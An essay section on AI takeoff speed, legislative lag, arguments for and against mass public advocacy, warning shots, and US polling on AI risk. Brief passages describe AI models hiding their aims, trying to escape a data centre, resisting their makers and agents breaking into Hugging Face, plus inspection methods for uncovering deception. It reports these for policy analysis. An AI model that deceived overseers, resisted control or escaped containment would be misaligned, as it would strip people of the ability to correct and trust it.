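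The same calculation can be run backwards to find how early the public would have to react. Let *d* be the doubling time, *A* the task length at which people become alarmed, and *D* the task length at which the last useful decision can be made. The time between those two points is T = *d* × log₂(*D*/*A*), which exceeds the lag L only if *D*/*A* is greater than 2 to the power of L/*d*. Suppose, for illustration, that the last useful decision comes when AIs can complete 10,000-hour projects, about five years of one person's work. With a two-year lag and a 3.6-month doubling time, the public would have to become alarmed while AIs were still doing 100-hour tasks. At the slowest rate in the table, it could wait until they were doing 760-hour tasks.

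Several people have questioned the measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, an error that large is 1.2 doublings and shifts the dates by about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth therefore took little improvement in capability, and a hundredfold increase in the horizon doesn't mean AI is a hundred times more capable.

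*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a bigger problem by comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. If AI improves much more slowly at messy real work than on tests, T is longer than the table suggests, but the public will also see less to be alarmed by.

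Even so, the example shows that a takeoff can be gradual by the old standard and still move too fast for a legislature to keep up. A hundredfold increase in task length over two years is much slower than the final explosion Yudkowsky had expected, which would take weeks or hours. But it could easily happen inside a takeoff that Christiano would call slow, since his test allows four years for world output to double. At the current rate, task length would grow about ten-thousandfold over those four years.

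### A fast final phase

A constant doubling time may be too generous, because AI that does AI research could shorten it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has long expected this. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to the view that AI will spread slowly, predicted that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. The group agreed with its opponents that there would be no sudden jump, but compared progress to the face of Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

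In November 2026 the group shortened its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the team member with the shortest timelines had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

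Suppose the last chance to make a useful decision comes at the end of 2027. Someone who became alarmed in November 2026 would have about thirteen months, which is too short if legislation lags public alarm by two years, but long enough for an emergency law. Counting from the May 2023 statement on extinction risk gives more than four and a half years, which is ample. Whether the public has run out of time therefore depends partly on whether we count from 2023, and on how much of the work done since then a new law could build on.

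The group changed its mind mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company and concluded that AI progress there was running at about twice its earlier rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

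The redactions matter for public pressure because people cannot be alarmed by evidence they cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, and that only the unreleased models ruled this out. Mowshowitz backed Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Pushing for the subpoena would be a modest but well-aimed use of public pressure, since earlier disclosure alarms people sooner and so lengthens T.

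There are doubts about the fast phase too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating, two questions that readers of the METR assessment had tended to merge. Davidson's estimate for the first changed a lot. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back after automation, and Davidson called an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Governments could therefore still have several years to act after a company automates its research in 2027. Nobody can safely plan on those years, though, and a campaign that would succeed only in 2030 relies on the computing shortage to slow progress.

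### Barnett's case against public advocacy

Matthew Barnett argued in late 2023 that a gradual takeoff weakens the case for mass advocacy. If AI develops in public view, he reasoned, society will notice the danger without much help, so advocates should spend their time on something else.

He began with the "assumption of an inattentive humanity": that society will fail to see the risks of AI until too late, or do little about them, unless people from the AI safety community intervene. This assumption made sense for a fast local takeoff, in which there is little to see, but writers had also used it in stories of gradual takeoff. In a story that the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn published in 2022, a virus made with AI's help kills about 1,000 people, and another model attempts to start a cult and then tries to escape from its data centre. People forget the news as quickly as they would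 an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam.

The researcher Stefan Schubert called this implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't expect one spill to be followed by a wave of others, whereas harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them far more.

Barnett thought events had strengthened Schubert's point. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, Congress held hearings, and prominent scientists signed the two public letters. All this happened while AI was still relatively harmless and had barely affected the economy. The timing suggested to Barnett that impressive language models, rather than any special effort by the safety community, had caused these events.

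He therefore predicted that governments would treat AI as they had treated many earlier technologies, with rules that grew broader and stricter as the systems improved and popular fear rose. He gave three reasons: people think ahead and often listen to experts; AI abilities will grow noticeably over years, so researchers can demonstrate and study failures; and ordinary people care about not dying anyway.

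Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told Barnett that he didn't expect governments to adopt tests that a model could not pass by hiding its real aims. Barnett replied with a 60 to 90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Inspectors might put a model in a simulated world, question it after tampering with its internal settings (he called this getting it "drunk"), or check its answers with a second model trained as a lie detector. He did not claim these methods would be foolproof. If deception proved very hard to catch, he expected the evidence to pile up and regulators to adapt.

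Barnett worried mainly about clumsy laws. For example, the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 to stop piracy, but it banned people from breaking digital locks even when they copied nothing illegally. Some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography worldwide. Barnett reasoned that if strong AI regulation was coming anyway, an extra hour of work would do more good by improving the rules than by making them more likely. He therefore favoured careful messages and expert-guided policymaking over "blanket public advocacy".

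The conclusion depends on public attention lasting and turning into law without much organised effort. Barnett's evidence for this is weaker than he supposed, because nonprofits devoted to large-scale risks had organised both letters. If campaigning is part of the reason society notices, telling campaigners to stop because society is noticing could undo the effect.

### How the argument has fared since 2023

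As of December 2026, Barnett looks mostly right that people would not sleep through the arrival of powerful AI. He was also right to expect some law on deception. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls. This falls short of the rules for finding deception that he expected by 2035, but it is a step toward them.

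His prediction that national rules would steadily tighten was less accurate. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, and within weeks the Paris summit shifted its focus towards AI's opportunities. A 2026 review of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, *Plan A by AI 2040*, said that politicians were still not taking the danger very seriously, though opinions were shifting so fast that they revealed little about the following year. Rules that tighten in one term and loosen in the next do not fit the view that society slows AI development by default. It is fairer to say that concern rose by default but policy did not reliably follow.

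The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents resembles one of Hobbhahn's fictional incidents. But it is only a weak test of Schubert's reply, because it killed nobody and was far less frightening than an engineered virus.

The date of the forecast may matter more than the percentage. A rule adopted in 2034 would prove Barnett right, but it would come about seven years too late if Lifland and colleagues are even roughly correct. Barnett assumed that regulators could learn from each generation of models before the next one mattered. That requires L to be short compared with the time between generations. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is hard to believe that any legislature, even an attentive one, could act that quickly.

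### Three roles for the public

Strategists who accept that the public matters still disagree about what it is for.

| Role | What the public contributes | What has to be true of the timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default brake | Demand for rules, which experts then steer | T is long enough for ordinary lawmaking | The rules may cover products and miss research |
| Source of political will | Support that makes costly safety plans possible | T is long enough for negotiation and inspection | Alarm may push governments to race |
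| Reserve | An organised response to a warning shot | L is short because the bill already exists | The incident may come too late or teach the wrong lesson |

Barnett expects public resistance to slow AI by default, and history offers some support for this view. Public unease slowed nuclear power, genetically modified crops in Europe and human gene editing, often over concerns much less serious than extinction. With AI, the strongest fear could be of losing jobs. A coalition of worried workers might slow the industry while caring little about superintelligence, but it would naturally target the products that replace them. Its demands, like the clumsy rules that Grace was willing to accept, could leave laboratory research untouched. That gap would do the most harm in the fast final phase that the AI Futures Project expects.

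Some people see the public as a source of political will. They start from a safety plan and ask what it would take to carry it out. In a 2025 post, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted plans by the political will they require. Plan A needs enough for a strong international agreement to slow down. In plan B there is no such agreement, but the US government helps to gain time. Plan C relies on the leading company to use its own lead for safety work. Under plan D the company mostly doesn't bother, and a small group of concerned staff do what they can. The ranking alone doesn't justify mass advocacy, because political will can come from officials as easily as from voters. But it does show what advocacy might achieve, since moving a country from plan C to plan B could help a great deal even if plan A stayed out of reach.

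The AI Futures Project later worked out its own Plan A in detail, and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists Greenblatt among the people behind it. Under the plan, described in the July 2026 blog essay *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them into data centres that each side could inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI together. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. That delay is part of L, and public anger cannot shorten it much once the crisis has begun, but engineers can start on the equipment now without waiting for voters.

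Oddly, the plan doesn't explain where the political will for an agreement would come from. In its scenario, America simply makes good decisions, and trustworthy AI forecasters later help voters and politicians make more of them. That help would come after the agreement, so it can't explain how the agreement got signed. Mass advocates could reasonably say that they are working on this missing part of the plan.

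More alarm does not always help. A strategist writing in 2025 about how to slow AI described a "valley of doom" in governments' awareness. A government that barely notices advanced AI may let worries about jobs or children slow its development. One that fully grasps the danger may seek a treaty. In between, a government understands that AI brings power but sees China as the threat, so it races to build AI first. Public pressure could move a government past this middle stage or leave it there, depending on whether people fear the AI itself or a foreign country getting it first.

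### Waiting for a warning shot

The remaining role is to stay ready for a warning shot, a visible AI incident short of catastrophe that alerts the public or governments. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. On this view, a campaign can look like a failure for years because its members, its contacts in the legislature and its draft bill are of little use until the incident. L then falls from years to perhaps weeks. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* guessed, with low confidence, that the alarms were roughly on course to scare governments into a deal.

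The incident would have to make people worry about the right danger. If terrorists used an AI to attack a water supply, many people would blame the terrorists, and some would conclude that their own side needed stronger AI for defence. An AI that visibly resisted its makers would be more useful to campaigners, even if it did little damage and wasn't good evidence of extinction risk. The public reaction to nuclear accidents was often out of proportion to the harm. In the first days and weeks, people who had already been explaining the danger would probably win the argument over what the incident meant.

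Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that warning shots would make much difference. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people but did not lead governments to stop risky research on viruses. Biological laboratories often run on public money, so they should have been easier to restrain than a rich and popular industry. Since governments had not stopped even that research, he saw little hope that they would restrain AI.

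This is strong evidence, but readers of the post noticed a gap in it. One asked whether grassroots support for pandemic prevention could really be so hard to get, and whether anybody was trying. Another knew of nobody working on it seriously. A third named one group, which announced on its website in October 2022 that its operations were on hold. So the pandemic was a warning shot with almost no organised constituency ready to respond. It shows that a disaster doesn't produce good policy on its own, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when such a constituency exists.

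### What COVID-19 suggests about slow disasters

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna drew a broader comparison between the pandemic and a gradual AI takeoff in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. A gradual takeoff is supposed to be safer because people can learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. People had all three chances with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. Many countries had learned too little from SARS, a related virus that spread in 2003, and did not use February 2020 to stock up on masks and tests. As late as March, articles still called the disease no worse than flu.

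Critics replied that a pandemic is more like a fast takeoff, because it unfolds in weeks. Krakovna partly agreed, saying that the scramble of 2020 was a better guide to a takeoff lasting months, while the poor preparation before 2020 was a better guide to one lasting years. The second comparison is more worrying for anyone who hopes to use the slow years well, since governments had seventeen years to prepare after SARS.

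The AI Futures Project has used the same episode to explain why alarm comes late. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps: "growthers", who extrapolated the curve, and "base-raters", who noted that very bad things seldom happen. Base-raters are usually right, so sensible people join them. But when something doubles every few months, waiting until the trend is obvious uses up most of T.

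A later essay, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, looked back over the whole pandemic and predicted a middling response to AI, with plenty of misinformation and a debate that would turn partisan as soon as AI affected real politics. The essay argued that this was a reason to worry less, because extreme outcomes are rare. A commenter pointed out that a middling response is not reassuring if it ends in disaster. The essay's prediction about politics is more useful than its reassurance, because a public that splits along party lines may be very alarmed and still give lawmakers no clear instruction.

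These accounts leave out how fast governments moved once they were frightened. Within weeks in March 2020, many closed schools and borders and told people to stay at home, measures that would have seemed impossible in January. Lasting prevention took much longer. The members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they left part of it for further negotiation. A government frightened by AI might likewise order a data centre to shut down within days and then spend years arguing about who may inspect it. Campaigners who are counting on a warning shot would therefore do well to push now for the measures that take longest to agree on, such as rights of inspection and a legal power to halt a training run.

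## What polls measure: concern, support and salience

Public pressure, before or after an incident, has to start with people who are worried about AI. Most Americans now tell pollsters that they are. The conclusions campaigners and lawmakers can draw from this depend on how pollsters worded the question and whether respondents still care after the poll.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which together make up the 73% in the headlines. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down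 AI development", and 9% opposed it.

The words "future", "could" and "potentially" in the survival question each make it easier to express concern, and a person can reasonably be somewhat concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. The 73% also don't all fear the same thing. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who mainly fears terrorists using chatbots may want quite different laws from someone who fears that nobody will be able to switch an AI system off.

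*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% saw a very small chance or none. The poll also found that 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out, which is harder to take at face value. If one in six Americans believed this as they believe everyday facts, their behaviour would surely show it. Some of them probably meant only that it was possible.

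The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to one of the respondents, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. He worried first about his own job, then brought up *Terminator*, a film that AI safety people had spent years distancing themselves from, and said he could do nothing to control AI.

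In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

All four polls came soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and Dario Amodei called on the leading companies to slow down together. This alarming news may have raised some of the numbers for a few weeks, but it didn't change the general mood much. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of people said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in September.

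In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data checks whether negative views of AI depend on the pollster. He compares surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, all of which sample people at random. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Strong views were also mostly negative. In Ipsos's October survey of 2,545 adults, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

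### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

The longest useful series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives these percentages:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
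| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Almost the whole change happened at once. Pew took the 2022 reading in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 reading at the start of August. The 14-point jump therefore covers the months in which ChatGPT spread and the two public letters appeared. It fits Matthew Barnett's view that impressive products alarm people without much help from campaigners, and it fits the view that the letters did it. The series can't separate the two. (Pew's 2021 question spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a short definition, so the first column is slightly less comparable. The jump came later.)

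The flat stretch afterwards ought to bother advocates more. PauseAI and most of the other mass campaigns began in 2023 or later, and over three years of their work the share of concerned Americans has stayed between 50% and 52%. The campaigns may have kept that share from falling as people got used to AI products, or they may have had little effect on it.

Other series did move in 2026. Semafor reported that Gallup and Bentley University found nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes. Quinnipiac's 55% in March was 11 points higher than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August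 2026.

People who were already worried may have become more so, which would reconcile these results with the plateau in Pew's polling. Pew's question has only three answers, so someone who went from uneasy to furious would pick the same one both times.

### More optimism in Asia and Latin America

Most of this polling is American, and opinion elsewhere can be very different. *What does the public think about AI?*, a survey review by the research institute GovAI, finds mixed sentiment that may lean towards concern in the United States and Britain, and cautions against generalising to other parts of the world.

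In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. The same company's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The gap was already wide in 2024, when 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products did more good than harm, against 39% in the United States, according to an Ipsos survey reproduced in Stanford's *AI Index*. Those numbers probably exaggerate the contrast, since online panels in poorer countries reach mostly educated city-dwellers, and some people in China may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

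Greater familiarity with AI does not clearly go with less worry. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that rich countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within the United States, Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all Americans. In 2023, a reader of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's post predicted that people would grow comfortable with useful AI products and stop worrying, but people have adopted the products and still worry.

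This weakens the hope that public opinion will produce an agreement between Washington and Beijing. American voters can press only their own government, and the Chinese public seems unlikely to press Beijing in the same direction.

### What the margin of error covers

A pollster questions a sample, so luck alone will move the result a little. Suppose a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people gives some answer. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is

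1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true one. About 95% of random samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly (*p* = 0.5). For a sample of 1,000 people, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points in either direction. Because *n* is under the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.

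Real surveys are a little less precise than that. If too few young men answer, the pollster gives each young man's answer more weight, which makes the results as imprecise as those from a smaller sample. The "design effect" measures this loss of precision, and the margin of error is multiplied by its square root. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 with a design effect of 1.67. The plain formula gives 2.7 points, and multiplying by √1.67 gives the 3.5 that the centre reported. Some pollsters don't make this adjustment. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey*, which the Bullfinch Group ran for the progressive campaign organisation Demand Progress, gives ±2.19 points for 2,000 adults. This is the plain formula's result, with nothing added for weighting.

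A poll's margin of error reflects chance in who answers, but not the effect of the questions. Fox News notes in the small print of a poll of about 1,000 voters, which has a margin of 3 points, that the wording and order of questions can also influence results.

### From 21% to 68% for stopping AI

Support for an AI policy can depend on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit that favors AI regulation and publishes AI polls to influence policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. One option was to bar AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

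The 42-point difference is ten times the survey's stated margin of 4.2 points. A second pair of questions, on local data centres, gives an even cleaner comparison because the institute kept the wording of the ban identical. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. Even if each version went to only half the sample, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points.

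Respondents' answers were consistent. The typical respondent seems to like mandatory standards best, a temporary ban second and no regulation least, and someone with those preferences will choose the ban over no regulation but standards over the ban. Support for a ban therefore can't be measured without specifying the alternative.

This explains most of the disagreement between pollsters in September. CBS found people wanting to slow AI down without stopping it. Eight days earlier, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported wide support for a bill, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Between them lie Quinnipiac's question, which offered four options for what AI companies should do, and Politico's, which set a pause against carrying on for the sake of the benefits.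 The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter of 2023, had asked a year earlier about an immediate pause until safety is proven. In order of the result:

| Poll | What people could choose | For stopping or pausing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, among them stopping until safety can be evaluated (shown here) and slowing down (47%) | 30% |
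| Politico, September 2026 | A pause, or carrying on for the benefits | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Poll in Common Dreams, September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% |

Support for stopping or pausing AI is low in polls that offer a milder restriction and high in polls that don't. Someone who would rather slow AI than stop it can say so in the CBS poll and still sincerely support a pause bill in another, because a question about a single bill usually offers only support or opposition.

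Legislators, like poll respondents, choose among the options they are given. Campaigners for a pause can claim a large majority as long as the only alternative is doing nothing. If a rival lawmaker introduces a bill that sets moderate safety standards, most of that majority will probably prefer it. Control over which proposals reach a vote may therefore matter more than another ten points of public support.

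Some results hardly change with the wording. When AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI, respondents chose between too fast (64%), about right (27%) and too slow (8%). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. The extra option drew people away from "about right" (19%) and "too slowly" (2%), while "too quickly" barely changed (63%). In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, six in ten registered voters said in January that the use of AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) got 71% in early May and a few points less with a similar question three weeks later.

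Roser found the same pattern in feelings about AI generally. Pew's question offers a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% gave a positive answer. Quinnipiac's March question offered no middle answer, and 34% said AI would do more good than harm. The negative share was 52% in one survey and 55% in the other. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the people who sound positive about AI would choose a middle answer if they could, while most of the critics would stay negative.

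### Gaps between parties and ages

Wording also affects how divided the country looks. The AI Policy Institute reported that partisan differences were "negligible", which was true of its main questions. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. But the survey asked people to agree or disagree with a statement that few would oppose, which left little room for the parties to differ.

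The partisan gap is larger on harder questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll conducted 18–21 September. The gap was smaller on Politico's question about the destruction of humanity, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance.

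This partisan gap may be new. In late 2024, a Rutgers survey found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Trump has since opposed slowing AI development, and Democrats have become the more worried party. Republicans still lean towards concern, so a cross-party coalition remains possible. But the sources that describe opinion on AI as simply bipartisan rely on the questions that are easiest to agree with.

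The findings on age are less consistent. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those over 64, the widest gap it found between any groups. But AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, and in the Gallup and Bentley survey nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, well above the national figure. A campaign would therefore target older people if it relied on the first survey, but younger people if it relied on the other two.

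Differences in the questions and in the samples could each explain part of the disagreement. The AI Policy Institute recruits from opt-in online panels, which anybody can join, and these are particularly unreliable for young people. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly chosen panel, the figure was 3%. The random samples deserve more trust here, though their results aren't all consistent either, since Fox News found in January that voters over 64 were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast.

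### Polling as a campaign tool

Polling on advanced AI began as academic research. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of the Oxford centre that later became GovAI, had YouGov survey 2,000 American adults. They found that 82% thought AI and robots needed careful management, while 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. The figures interested other academics, but no campaign depended on them.

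The AI Policy Institute, which Daniel Colson founded in 2023, uses polls to win arguments. In its first poll, in August 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Journalists quoted the result for years. The institute designs and runs its own surveys, and works fast enough to comment on a bill while legislators are still debating it.

The institute's January 2026 poll, *New Polling: Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, surveyed 2,830 likely voters in named congressional districts, such as Iowa's third and Pennsylvania's seventh. In the same release, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress, concluded: "that's why we need AI legislation now". Unlike a national poll, this one was aimed at members of Congress who might lose their seats. It was an inexpensive substitute for organising constituents, because members could see from the results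 that there were worried voters in their own districts.

Other groups commission polls for a single policy dispute. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) surveyed 2,257 likely voters over two days in November 2025, during the dispute over preemption, a federal rule that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. The AI Policy Institute also asked about preemption and found that 16% of voters wanted it, 50% preferred to leave states free to regulate until Congress passed its own law, and 20% preferred to leave them free permanently. Opponents of regulation do this too. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce described a state AI safety bill to voters as threatening small startups with heavy fines, and found that more of them opposed the bill than supported it.

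Critics complain that questions like these lead people to the desired answer, and some plainly do. The Bullfinch Group's survey for Demand Progress asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and the question gave developing biological and nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree that the risk of losing control of AI is serious *and* that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. The statement got 84% agreement, but someone who accepts the first half and doubts the second has no good answer. Mandatory standards did very well in the institute's forced-choice questions, but they were presented as a way to prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, which assumes that they would work.

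In its defence, the institute publishes the full wording of every question and says it pairs each option with the strongest objection. In 2023 it also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results closely matched. Because YouGov used identical wording, this tested the institute's sample but not its questions.

Independent polls provide much better evidence. Rutgers found that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The question gave a reason for each option. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards with a question that mentioned slower development as a drawback. The 63% that Demand Progress got with its leading question is lower than the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival.

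The advocates are therefore right that Americans want more regulation of AI, and Americans say so even when the questions aren't leading. But independent polls don't confirm the size of every majority, or support for the details of any particular bill. Few people have read one, so their answers can depend on which parts the pollster chooses to describe. This makes Quinnipiac's question on safety standards better evidence than a sponsor's question about its own bill, even though the bill is what legislators will vote on.

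### Does AI decide votes?

All the figures so far come from surveys that asked people specifically about AI, so they don't show how much people care about AI compared with other issues, such as the price of food. Political scientists usually measure this salience with an open question. Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting any answers. In 2025, half of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, but very few of Gallup's named it as the most important problem. The most common answers were the economy, immigration and the government itself.

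Gallup's "most important problem" question mixes how important a subject is with how badly it is going, as the political scientist Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2005. A voter may think national defence matters enormously but never name it in peacetime. Many people could likewise think AI is important but not yet a problem in their own lives. If so, Gallup's results would understate how fast AI could rise in the rankings after an accident.

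Pollsters can also ask people to rank several worries. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% said their biggest concern was higher electricity bills, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. In the same poll, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill. The AI issues that matter most in people's daily lives may be the ones least related to extinction.

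Asking people to predict an issue's salience is less useful. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. They may well be right, but people can expect an issue to become more important and still not consider it when they vote.

In *The American Voter* (1960), Angus Campbell and colleagues set out three conditions an issue must meet before it can decide someone's vote. The person must have an opinion on it, feel strongly about it, and think one party would handle it better than the other. Most Americans now meet the first condition on AI. A minority seems to meet the second, going by the 38% who are very concerned about human survival, the 30% who are angry and the 17% who call AI extremely bad for society.

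AI falls short on the third. When AP-NORC asked which party people trusted to do a better job of handling AI, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither and most of the rest trusted both equally. More than half of adults therefore preferred neither party on AI. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own would handle it better. A junior-high teacher in Utah, frustrated with Trump for letting companies do as they liked, told Ortutay and Sanders that she didn't think the Democrats would do better.

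If 2% of the voters in a congressional district with 300,000 voters cared enough about AI to change their vote over it, that would be 6,000 people.

- If all 6,000 move from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 12,000 votes, or 4 points. That would decide a close race.
- If 4,000 move one way and 2,000 the other, the gap changes by 4,000 votes, or 1.3 points.
- If they see no difference between the candidates, it doesn't change at all.

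The 2% is invented, but the calculation doesn't use the 192,000 voters in such a district who think AI is developing too fast. A candidate can learn very little from polls of general concern about the figure it does use. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, an article by Mousicos (2026), has this problem. Its evidence is a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Opposition that broad could affect an election only if some candidates shared it, others didn't, and voters knew which ones did.

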